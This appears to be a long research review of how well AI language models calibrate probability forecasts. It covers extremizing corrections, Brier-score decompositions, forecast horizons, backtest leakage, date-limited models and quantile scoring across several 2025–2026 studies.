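One such reason is that the forecasts in both cases combined answers from several people or several runs. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains that an average of calibrated forecasts is generally too close to 50%, even though nobody in the group has hedged. In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues had offered two intuitive justifications for extremizing such averages, or moving them away from 50%, and other researchers had found that extremizing improved forecasts of international events.

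In an example from Satopää and colleagues, a basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip come up heads and give the probability that it is the two-headed coin. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so both correctly say 2/3, and their average is 2/3. If they watched the same flip, that is also the right combined answer. If they watched different flips, the two heads together make the odds four to one, so the right answer is 4/5. Getting from the average to 4/5 requires multiplying the log odds by exactly 2, even though both forecasters were honest.

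The forecasts alone do not show which case applies. What matters is how much separate information the forecasters have, and disagreement between them offers a clue. Suppose every forecaster is calibrated. Let *V* be the variance of the average forecast from question to question, and *D* the typical variance of individual forecasts around that average on a single question. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcomes equals its own variance, so the average forecast's covariance with the outcomes is *V* + *D*. The straight line that best predicts the outcomes from the average therefore has the slope

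(*V* + *D*) / *V* = 1 + *D*/*V*.

Where forecasters always agree, *D* is zero and the average needs no stretching. The more they disagree, the more stretching it needs.

Bridgewater's figures allow a rough estimate of *D*. The Brier score of an average forecast is lower than the average score of the individual forecasts by exactly the variance among them. A single run, picked at random for each question, scored 0.1182, and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, so *D* is about 0.004. If around 40% of the events happened and the runs were roughly calibrated, *V* would be about 0.12. The slope would then be about 1.04, and stretching the average along that line would improve the score by less than 0.0002, compared with the actual gain of 0.0064.

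This calculation is rough, because a slope for probabilities differs from a multiplier for log odds, and a nonlinear correction can improve the score more than a linear one. *D* is also uncertain, since unaggregated forecasts scored 0.1199 in another comparison in the same report. But ten copies of one model with the same search tools probably share most of their information, and they disagreed too little for averaging to explain much of the gain. About eight superforecasters answered each question, but they had their own sources and ways of thinking, so averaging could plausibly account for much of their 1.72.

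A gain from extremizing therefore doesn't prove hedging, but Bridgewater's individual runs probably did give probabilities somewhat too close to 50% on these questions. A more direct test would apply the multiplier to single forecasts.

### The same correction on single forecasts

Bridgewater's laboratory has since published something close to that test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, searched the web and answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Its raw forecasts scored 0.1517. Platt scaling with √3 made the score 1.7% worse, while shrinkage, which pulls forecasts closer together, made it 0.9% better.

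A multiplier of 1.73 gave a worse score than no correction, so the best multiplier was below about 1.37 if the score worsens about equally on either side of it. These forecasts may still have been slightly too close to 50%, but not nearly enough to need Bridgewater's earlier correction. This is more surprising because the prompt included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence but none about excessive caution, which should, if anything, have encouraged hedging.

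Random error may explain why the √3 correction helped in one study and hurt in the other. If a forecaster's answers vary randomly, the extreme ones will tend to be too extreme. A model that habitually hedges can therefore still give single answers that are too bold, if they contain enough noise. Averaging removes much of that noise and reveals the hedging. Averaging ten runs of the GPT-5.1 forecaster improved its score by 6.6%, compared with about 3.6% in the 2025 report. The forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. The explanation remains untested because the two studies also used different models, prompts and questions.

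Hedging also depends on the kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that tends to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data series. Its developers tried a version of Platt scaling with one slope for all of ForecastBench's nine sources and a separate shift for each. The shifts can move a source's forecasts toward Yes or toward No, but correcting underconfidence on one source and overconfidence on another would require separate slopes.

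### Studies that find overconfidence

Nel (2025) reached the opposite diagnosis in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that settled in October and November 2025. Five models saw only each question and its rules, without news. Nel reports that all five were overconfident, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40% would have. GPT-5.2 did worst, with a Brier score of 0.433. When it gave a probability above 90%, the event happened only 34% of the time.

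Most of that last result appears to come from models reporting the wrong probability. The prompt called for a yes or no, then the model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. It had evidently given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident No as a confident Yes. Three of the other models made the same mistake on many questions.

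How a model read the instruction hardly matters for some of Nel's figures, because they measure confidence as the distance from 50% in either direction and compare it with how often the yes-or-no answer was correct.

| Model | Answers of No | Probabilities below 50% | Average confidence | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 74% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 74% | 64% |
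| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80% | 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 82% | 66% |

All five models were still too confident, by 5 to 16 points. When they claimed more than 90% confidence, their answers were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Models with no access to news had good reason to stay near the base rate, but they didn't. Nel suggests that RLHF may be to blame because people prefer answers that sound confident, while Bridgewater blames the same training stage for timidity. Neither study compares models before and after RLHF, which would be needed to test these explanations.

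*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions across six subjects, with and without news articles. Without news, calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, ranged from 9 points for GPT-5 on geopolitics to 49 points for GPT-4.1 on sports. News helped on some subjects and hurt on others. In one case, headlines about tariffs "likely" to reach 150% led a model to switch from a correct No to an incorrect Yes.

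The same ambiguity seems to have affected this study. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but received a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. Some of the probabilities must therefore have been for No, while the researchers scored them as the chance of Yes. With 25 questions per subject, the remaining differences are also imprecise. One of the mistakes labeled "overconfident" was a forecast of 54% that the S&P 500 share index would close above a certain level, which is close to even odds.

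An earlier benchmark, FOReCAst, is sometimes also cited as evidence of poor calibration. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested small and mostly old models, from GPT-2 to the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, on Metaculus questions. They found that more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. GPT-2 XL answered 67% of yes-or-no questions correctly but had a calibration score of 0.45, where lower is better. OLMo-7B-Instruct answered 65% correctly and scored 0.38.

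These results do not show whether the models were underconfident or overconfident. Most of the models could not produce sensible percentages when asked, so the researchers derived confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to words. They compared this confidence with a reference calculated from the Metaculus crowd's final forecast. The reference never exceeds 73%, even when the crowd is certain and right, so a model that was also certain and right would be penalized for its confidence.

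### Separating ignorance from hedging

Splitting the Brier score into its parts shows how much of an AI forecaster's error a correction could remove. Li, Li and Cong (2026) did this for Claude Opus on Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They gave six models 3,000 settled questions, with no news or other context, and looked separately at events after the models' training data ended. On those events, the four Claude models did better than the base rate, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192 against about 0.216. The smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the base rate, and the larger did about equally well.

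For Opus, the split on these later events was

0.193 = 0.012 (reliability) − 0.034 (resolution) + 0.215 (uncertainty).

Even a perfect correction could remove only the reliability term of 0.012, leaving a score of 0.181. Opus's main weakness was low resolution, as expected of a forecaster that knows little about recent events. On events from before the end of its training data, which it might have read about, its forecasts distinguished events better (resolution of 0.048) but were further from the observed frequencies (reliability term of 0.023).

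A reliability term of 0.012 is not trivial, since it corresponds to a typical gap of 11 points between forecast probability and observed frequency and is about twice what Bridgewater gained from its correction. But it does not show the direction of the error. Opus could have the same reliability term whether it was hedging or overconfident, as the 60/40 and 100/0 forecasters do.

Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the Claude models as converging on "the same hedged predictions". They cite the average correlation between the errors of two Claude models, which rose from 0.53 to 0.75 on events after training. But the correlation would also rise if the models simply lacked information about those events. If every model gives a probability near 30%, they all make a small error when the event doesn't happen and a large one when it does, so their errors are correlated.

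In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use the same split to explain how a forecaster can beat a market, either by separating events better or by being better calibrated. Their benchmark collects forecasts on Polymarket questions and stores them on a public blockchain so that nobody can alter them later. The paper includes a table of scores for named models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the scores come from a simulation and the names are placeholders, so the table is not evidence about whether real models hedge.

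The paper gives the variance of the difference between two forecasts' Brier scores as 4*q*(1 − *q*)*d*², where *q* is the event's probability and *d* is the difference between the forecasts. The formula also applies to a single forecast before and after correction. If the √3 correction moves a typical forecast by about 8 points, and typical events have a chance of around 75%, the standard error of the mean difference over 498 questions is about 0.003. Bridgewater's gain of 0.0064 is then roughly two standard errors, and the 2026 loss of 0.0025 is about one. Both estimates assume independent questions, which is optimistic for large batches asked at the same time, because one swing in the markets can settle dozens of questions in the same direction.

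### Using a short-range correction on distant questions

Even if √3 were exactly right for events a month away, it might be wrong for events ten years away. In the earlier example of two evenly matched companies, today's leader has a 95% chance of being in front after one month and a 64% chance after twelve. Suppose an AI forecaster hedges on the first question, saying 85%, but correctly says 64% on the second. Multiplying the log odds by √3 raises the one-month forecast to about 95%, but it also raises the twelve-month forecast to 73%, which adds about 0.008 to its expected Brier score. The 64% forecast was only 0.02 better than a constant 50%, so the correction removes about 40% of that advantage.

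Extremizing can do more damage when events are rare, because it moves forecasts away from 50% rather than away from the base rate. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, 23% of the border cases changed within twenty-five years, so a forecaster with no specific knowledge should give each case 23%. The correction would lower this to 11% and worsen the expected score by 0.014. It would do similar harm when a forecaster gives an event a 73% chance of happening within thirty years because they are unsure whether the yearly risk is 2% or 18%. The correction would raise that forecast to 85%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new about the risk.

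A short-range multiplier such as √3 could also be too weak, leaving much of the hedging in place if models hedge more on more distant questions. When a system averages several forecasts, how far the average should be moved away from 50% depends on how much the forecasts disagree, which may also change with distance. The correction's slope and shift therefore need to be fitted to outcomes at the horizon in question. This can't yet be done at ten years, because no ten-year forecast by a language model has come due.

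## AI accuracy from hours to years ahead

Most tests of AI forecasters on real events use forecasts made a few hours to six months ahead. They usually report how much error grows with that distance, which is little evidence about hedging because error also grows for forecasters that don't hedge. Testing for hedging requires measuring calibration and sharpness at each distance, or finding a result with only one possible explanation.

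### Ahead of the market early, behind it late

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast the outcomes of live contracts on the prediction market Kalshi. The data cover 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. For each event, a search model collects news, and every forecasting model receives the same news and the current market prices. The models forecast again each time half of the remaining time has passed, so an event first forecast sixteen days ahead is forecast again at eight days, four days, two days and so on.

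The Brier scores of both the models and the market improved as events approached. Several leading models scored better than the market far from settlement, but the market overtook them near settlement, which Yang and colleagues attribute to traders absorbing breaking news faster. In some sports markets, people can trade during the match, so the researchers left out forecasts from the last three hours when they compared the models overall. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

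The models' scores relative to the market are more informative than their raw scores. The long-range and short-range groups contain different events, but at each distance the models and the market are scored on the same mix.

Speed can't fully explain the reversal, because the models had access to the market price. A model that repeated that price would have tied with the market at every distance. The models must have done worse than the market near settlement because they departed from the price when they should have stayed close to it.

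Both halves of the pattern could arise if a model always moves the market price a tenth of the way toward 50%, because this improves prices that are too extreme and worsens accurate ones. If the price just before settlement is 97% and correct, the model forecasts 92.3%, and its expected Brier score is about 0.002 worse than the market's. If the price some weeks ahead is 80% when the true chance is 65%, the model forecasts 77%, and its expected score is about 0.008 better.

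Whether this happened depends on how well calibrated Kalshi's prices were at each distance. Page and Clemen found that distant prices in other markets erred the other way, staying too close to 50%. In those markets, the habit would make forecasts less accurate. Yang and colleagues report calibration only for all distances combined, with an error of about 4 points for GPT-5 and 7 points for the market.

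### Why forecasts look timid on events that happened

Yang and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with the market's on contracts that resolved Yes, using 100 of the events. Most models gave lower probabilities than the market, especially where the market was nearly certain, a pattern the researchers call systematic conservatism. Llama 4 Scout rarely went close to 100%, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely.

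Looking only at events that happened makes any less informed forecaster seem timid. Take a calibrated forecaster and a set of events of which a share *b* happen. The forecaster's average probability on the events that happened is

*b* + Var(*P*)/*b*,

where Var(*P*) is the variance of the forecasts across the whole set. Less information means a smaller variance, and so a lower average on those events.

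In the earlier example, half of the events had an 80% chance of happening and half had a 20% chance. A forecaster that can always tell the two groups apart gives an average probability of 68% to events that happen and 32% to events that don't. A forecaster that can tell them apart only half the time, and says 50% otherwise, gives averages of 59% and 41%. The second forecaster looks conservative whether or not the events happen, although its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

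This doesn't fully explain the models' lower averages in Prophet Arena, because the models were given the market price. If the prices were calibrated, a forecaster who made full use of them would average at least as high as the market on the events that happened. Since the models averaged lower, either they discarded some of the information in the price, as a hedging forecaster would, or the prices were too extreme. A better test would take every contract priced above 90%, whatever its outcome, and compare the market's and the models' probabilities with the share that resolved Yes.

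### The same question at eight distances

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the best design for measuring how distance affects forecasts of real events. It turns data series, such as the number of protests in a country or a chess player's rating, into questions about whether a figure will rise. Forecasters give a probability for each of eight dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, then one, three, five and ten years. Since all eight forecasts concern the same series, short-range and long-range forecasts can be compared on the same subject. Questions from prediction markets don't allow this comparison, because each has only one settlement date.

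The first published results, however, combine the four shortest distances, which range from 7 to 180 days ahead. On questions from data series, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.118 and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.138. These pooled scores don't show whether the gap grew with distance or whether the models' probabilities moved toward 50%.

ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so researchers can measure calibration at each time horizon as the questions resolve. Of the forecasts made in July 2024, the one-year forecasts came due in July 2025, the three-year forecasts come due in July 2027, and the ten-year forecasts come due in 2034.

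Any test of whether models hedge more on distant questions needs to allow for two features of the data. First, when a model doesn't answer a question from a data series, the system enters 50%, which would look like hedging if models skipped distant dates more often. Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question. Second, the right answer to "will this figure rise?" can become more certain with distance. If a share index tends to grow by 7% a year and typically strays from that by 16 percentage points, it has about a 52% chance of being higher in a week, 67% in a year and 92% in ten years. A model that always gave 60% would be overconfident at a week and much too cautious at ten years.

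### Forecasts of simulated worlds

A simulation can settle distant questions without a wait of years. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) builds a benchmark on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which several civilizations build cities, develop technology, trade and fight. The computer plays a game to turn 60 and writes a report of about 300 lines, with tables of each civilization's money, cities and technology, a list of events, and maps. It then continues the game and hides the result from the models, which answer questions such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

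The 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from 11 worlds and cover seven distances, from 30 to 210 turns after the report. To check that the models could read the report, they were also given questions about turn 60, the turn it describes. All nine models in the main comparison scored below 0.032 on these, so misreading explains little of their error on later turns.

The nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell to 0.264 at 210 turns. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so at 150 and 210 turns the models would on average have done better by answering 50% to every question.

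Hedging cannot produce such a score. Let *d* be a forecast's distance from 50%, positive if it is above and negative if it is below, and let *s* be 1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. The Brier score of that forecast is

0.25 + *d*² − *sd*.

The term *d*² is the penalty for leaning to either side of 50%, and *sd* is the reward for leaning to the correct side. An average score above 0.25 means that the penalty outweighed the reward. If the models leaned the right way at least as much as the wrong way, their forecasts at 150 turns must typically have been at least 19 points from 50%, since 0.19² is about 0.037.

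The formula also gives the size of the correction the forecasts needed. If every forecast's distance from 50% is multiplied by the same fraction, the best fraction is the average of *sd* divided by twice the average of *d*². That fraction is below one-half whenever the uncorrected score exceeds 0.25, as it did at both time horizons. The best uniform correction would therefore have moved the forecasts more than halfway to 50%, in the opposite direction from Bridgewater's correction.

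Not every model did this badly. Over all seven distances, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.220, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.313. More capable models tended to be more accurate, especially at short range. Across 31 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and a broad index of AI capability was 0.63 at 30 turns, 0.29 at 150 turns and 0.56 at 210 turns. Chance could explain the correlation at 150 turns. The same models' numerical forecasts also became less accurate with distance.

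Lee and colleagues give calibration diagrams for each model, but for each forecast distance they report only error. The worlds are also few and simplified, with rivals that follow fixed rules. Each world has hundreds of questions, so one unexpected war can spoil many forecasts at once. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying each game many times from turn 60 with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens would approximate its true chance, and a forecast could be compared with that chance instead of a single outcome.

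### Overconfidence at sixty days

Of these studies, *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring calibration by distance. It compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the ordinary method, a model reads all the evidence and gives probabilities. In the LEAP method, the model starts from a base rate or other prior estimate and judges each piece of evidence without seeing the rest. A fixed formula based on Bayes' rule then combines the judgments.

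The researchers tested both methods with GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks, grouped by forecasting distance into 7, 30 and 60 days. They measured overconfidence as the average amount by which the model's confidence in the answer it rated most likely exceeded its accuracy. Over all the tasks, overconfidence was 31.7 points for the ordinary method and 15.0 for LEAP. The difference between the methods grew from 13.3 points at 7 days to 23.3 points at 60 days.

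These last two figures are differences between the two methods. Since this measure can't fall below zero, the ordinary method's overconfidence at 60 days was at least 23.3 points, but it may have stayed near 30 points at every distance while LEAP's fell. Chen and colleagues interpret the widening gap as a sign that the ordinary method keeps committing to one answer when the evidence weakens, while LEAP becomes more cautious. That fits the results from the simulated worlds, but 60 tasks split into three groups are too few to establish it. The tasks also include numerical and multiple-choice questions, and the larger set they came from contains rewritten research puzzles as well as forecasts.

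The prior matters most in LEAP. Without it, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 9 for the full method and 18 for the ordinary method. On these tasks, combining evidence by formula didn't improve calibration unless the calculation started from a sensible prior.

### Small predictions of large moves

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on predicting how far a share price will move over horizons of 1 to 126 trading days, using earlier prices and news. The models give a single figure, not a probability, so the study can't measure calibration. A prediction in the wrong direction scores 0, and one in the right direction scores up to 100, depending on how closely its size matches the actual move.

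Distance affected the models' scores differently. GLM-5.3's score rose from 48.9 on questions up to 10 trading days ahead to 57.4 on questions 21 days or more ahead. The score of a 30-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for the task fell from 56.4 to 52.3.

Predicted moves were also much smaller than actual ones. The median ratio of predicted to actual moves was 0.44 for GLM-5.3, 0.39 for GPT-5.6 and 0.37 for Claude Fable 5. An accurate expected move should be smaller than the moves that follow, so these low ratios are not necessarily hedging, though they resemble it and Guo and colleagues count them as a weakness. If a share has a 55% chance of rising by 5% and a 45% chance of falling by 5%, its expected move is a rise of 0.5%. Under the study's scoring, predicting a 0.5% rise earns about 10 points on average, while predicting a 5% rise earns 55. The score is not proper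 for the expected move, because it rewards forecasters for predicting the size of a typical move. The two models that the researchers trained on this score had ratios of 0.79 and 0.86.

The choice of tasks also makes cautious forecasts look too cautious, because cases were selected partly by their outcome, as with contracts that resolved Yes. The researchers kept a task only if the evidence available at the time supported the move that later occurred. In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidates passed. Every system scored lower on the full set of 412 than on those 130, with GPT-5.6 falling from 38.6 to 26.6.

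The table shows what each study reports by distance and what it reports only in combination.

| Study | Distances | Reported by distance | Reported only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | From the last hours outward | Brier score of models and market | Calibration |
| Karger and colleagues, first results | 7 to 180 days | None | Brier score |
| Lee and colleagues | 30 to 210 game turns | Brier score | Calibration |
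| Chen and colleagues | 7, 30 and 60 days | Difference in overconfidence between two methods | Level of overconfidence |
| Guo and colleagues | Up to 10 days, and 21 to 126 days | Score for direction and size | Ratio of predicted to actual moves |

None of these results include both calibration and sharpness at each horizon for yes-or-no questions, and both are needed to estimate how an AI forecaster's recalibration slope changes with the horizon.

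### Why the evidence thins out beyond a year

Researchers can avoid waiting for events by running a backtest, in which they give a model only information from before some past date, ask it about later events, and score the answers immediately. The model must not have learned the outcomes in training, so the questions can only cover the period between the end of its training data and the present. That period is shortest for the newest models, which are the ones people most want to know about. In December 2026, it was only a few months for a model whose training data ended in mid-2026. A ten-year backtest would need a model trained on nothing from after 2016, and every strong language model has far more recent training data.

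*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how knowledge of the future can enter a backtest even inside the window, for example through the choice of questions. Suppose researchers in 2025 test a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have settled by 2025 if the answer was No. A model with access to the test date can deduce the answer without forecasting.

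Backtests can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster appear to hedge, and the problem gets worse with more distant deadlines. For example, one dataset of questions that settled by January 2024 includes the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By 2024, only a Yes could have settled it. If a calibrated forecaster gives many such events a 70% chance, the backtest will include only those that happened, so 70% will look much too low. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, give away their answers in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

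Search tools that leak information from after the forecast date make a model look bolder and better informed than it would have been. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018. Pages about the city's virology institute ranked near the top, although the institute became famous only during the pandemic. Even when the pages are old, a modern search engine's ranking can reflect later events. Other pages carry the wrong date or include text added later.

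A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its knowledge extended to November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The researchers could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had already discussed a November visit.

The three leading commercial and open models in the stock-price study scored worse over time, as they would if they remembered 2025 better than 2026. They came out between June and August 2026, after the first test period, which began in May 2025. Their scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points from the first period to the third, while the score of a simple rule that extends recent price trends stayed near 42. The simple rule beat all three models in the last period. Changes in the market could also have contributed to the decline.

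Even a backtest without leaks covers only one course of history. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who answers many questions about 2025 by assuming one winner of the American presidential election. If the guess is right, this forecaster outscores an honest rival on nearly every question. The researchers recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates. At a three-month horizon that takes a year or two, but four separate five-year periods take twenty years.

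### Models that know nothing after a fixed date

A more radical solution is to train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of chat models called ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Someone could ask the 1999 version about events in 2024 and score a 25-year forecast the same day. Asking successive versions about the same outcome would also give forecasts of it from many distances in time, as the theory of flattening requires.

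The researchers checked for leaks by having each version complete a list of American presidents. No version gave the right name for an election after its cutoff. This is limited evidence that nothing leaked, because the models also got 16 of the 83 earlier entries wrong. The 2016 version completed the entry for that year's election with "Martin Luther King". An automatic judge preferred the 1999 version's answers to those of a small ordinary chat model only 13% of the time. A model this weak probably knows too little to give useful probabilities about borders or wars, so a flat set of long-range forecasts from it would be hard to interpret.

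Larger models are narrowing the gap between date-restricted language models and ordinary ones. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, and saved a version for every year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 49% for the comparable ChronoGPT model and 69% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. Kelly and colleagues argue that most of the remaining difference comes from scale rather than the date restriction.

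The oldest versions are the most valuable for studying long-range forecasting, but they are also the weakest. Because the training text arrived in date order, the 2013 version was trained on far less of it than the 2024 version. If the 2013 version's forecasts of 2024 were flatter, the cause could be the distance or the model's weaker ability. Separating the two would require training each version on the same amount of text.

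Date-limited models are already useful as a baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a calendar quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the American economy had grown by more or less than 2% a year. They measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should score 0.5. A version of ChronoGPT trained on text through 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onward. It could not have known about those quarters, so general assumptions about dates and eras were enough to beat chance.

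Six of the seven ordinary models that Arunkumar and colleagues tested did better than date-limited models on the same quarters, so these models probably remembered some outcomes. It is unclear whether that memory improved their economic forecasts, because the test could reliably detect only differences in error of about 9% to 13%, and the estimated gains were smaller. The team concludes that researchers should compare a suspect model, question by question, with one that cannot know the answers, rather than with chance.

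Researchers can't yet use these models to test whether commercial systems hedge more on distant questions. He and colleagues trained theirs to follow instructions by imitating example answers, without the later training on human preferences that Bridgewater suspects of causing hedging. Researchers could use a date-limited model to measure how its own probabilities flatten with distance, but to detect hedging caused by preference training, they would have to give the model that training too, using nothing written after its cutoff.

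## Long-range forecasts that commit too much to a trend

Several studies have found that outcomes fall inside AI forecasters' ranges for distant quantities less often than the forecasts imply. Hedging would have the opposite effect, because it would make the ranges too wide. The most detailed evidence comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), which collected numerical forecasts of epidemics, prices and simulated civilizations from 29 language models. At long range, the more capable models tended to make worse forecasts, largely because they allowed for growth far beyond anything that happened.

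### Forecasts stated as quantiles

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with one probability. For a question with a numerical answer, such as how many measles cases a state will have in April, they often use quantiles to describe a range of possible numbers. The 90th percentile, for example, is the number the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. Merrill and colleagues asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

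Pinball loss is a score for a single quantile. If the forecaster states *q* for the quantile at level *τ* (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and the outcome is *y*, the loss is

*τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is below.

Under pinball loss, a 90th-percentile forecast receives a penalty of 90 points if the outcome is 100 above it and 10 points if the outcome is 100 below it. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the number they think has a 90% chance of exceeding the outcome. Unlike the Brier score, pinball loss has no maximum.

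Suppose two forecasters give the same quantiles for next month's cases, except for the highest one, and 900 cases then occur.

| Percentile | First forecaster | Loss | Second forecaster | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 600 | 30 | 600 | 30 |
| 25th | 800 | 25 | 800 | 25 |
| 50th | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 75th | 1,300 | 100 | 1,300 | 100 |
| 90th | 1,800 | 90 | 50,000 | 4,910 |
| Average | | 59 | | 1,023 |

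One bad quantile in five makes the second forecaster's average loss about 17 times as large.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole range at once. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*,

where 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 if *x* is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most *x*?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. Lower is better. As Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, doubling the average pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantiles gives nearly the same number.

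### The reversal in simulated worlds

Merrill and colleagues first used the simulated Freeciv worlds described earlier. The models forecast six quantities 30 to 210 turns ahead: a civilization's money, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard AI tests. A correlation of +1 would mean the more capable of any two models was always more accurate, and −1 that it was always less accurate.

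Across 28 models, the correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns. The 95% confidence interval for the 210-turn figure barely excludes zero (−0.72 to −0.02). However, the reversal was stronger (−0.68) when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families to avoid counting near-duplicate models several times.

The reversal appeared in money, territory, population and cities, the four quantities that can collapse. Technologies cannot be lost in these games, and the more capable models remained somewhat better at forecasting them. Money strongly influenced the result. It fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the worlds, and the correlation at 210 turns for the other three quantities alone was only −0.26, which chance could explain.

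### Growth that breaks

To find out what caused the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The language models saw 60 days of daily case counts, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days further. In every epidemic, a public-health intervention later reduced transmission and cases fell. More capable models tended to be less accurate (the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62). In a control where the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, and it stayed positive when the drop was permanent.

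The more capable models therefore do worse only when the growth before a sudden drop compounds. A count that grows by 10% a day becomes about 490 million times larger in 210 days. The simulated populations had at most a million people, so no count could have grown that much, but the models couldn't have known this from the unlabelled numbers. A model that recognizes exponential growth more accurately can make a far larger error by extending it.

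The pattern also appeared in real data when the models saw only numbers.

| Quantity | Distance | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
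| Measles cases in US states | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles cases in US states | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

The researchers chose the first three sets because they knew the growth had ended. The house-price histories, for instance, stopped in December 2005, near the peak of the American housing bubble. The measles set is a fairer test because it covers 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and includes mild seasons as well as severe ones. Even so, each history began at the late-summer low and covered the first 12 weeks of the rise, so a forecaster could expect a later peak and decline.

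Influenza did not show the reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for 50 recent flu series and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified fast growth followed by a break as the trigger for the reversal, and they attribute the null result to flu's milder growth. But the historical test included only seven models, so it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

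### Too high and too narrow

The loss of accuracy is concentrated at the 90th percentile. In the simulated worlds, for quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and accuracy at that percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns. There was no similar drop at the 10th percentile. More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth but left their 10th percentile roughly where it was.

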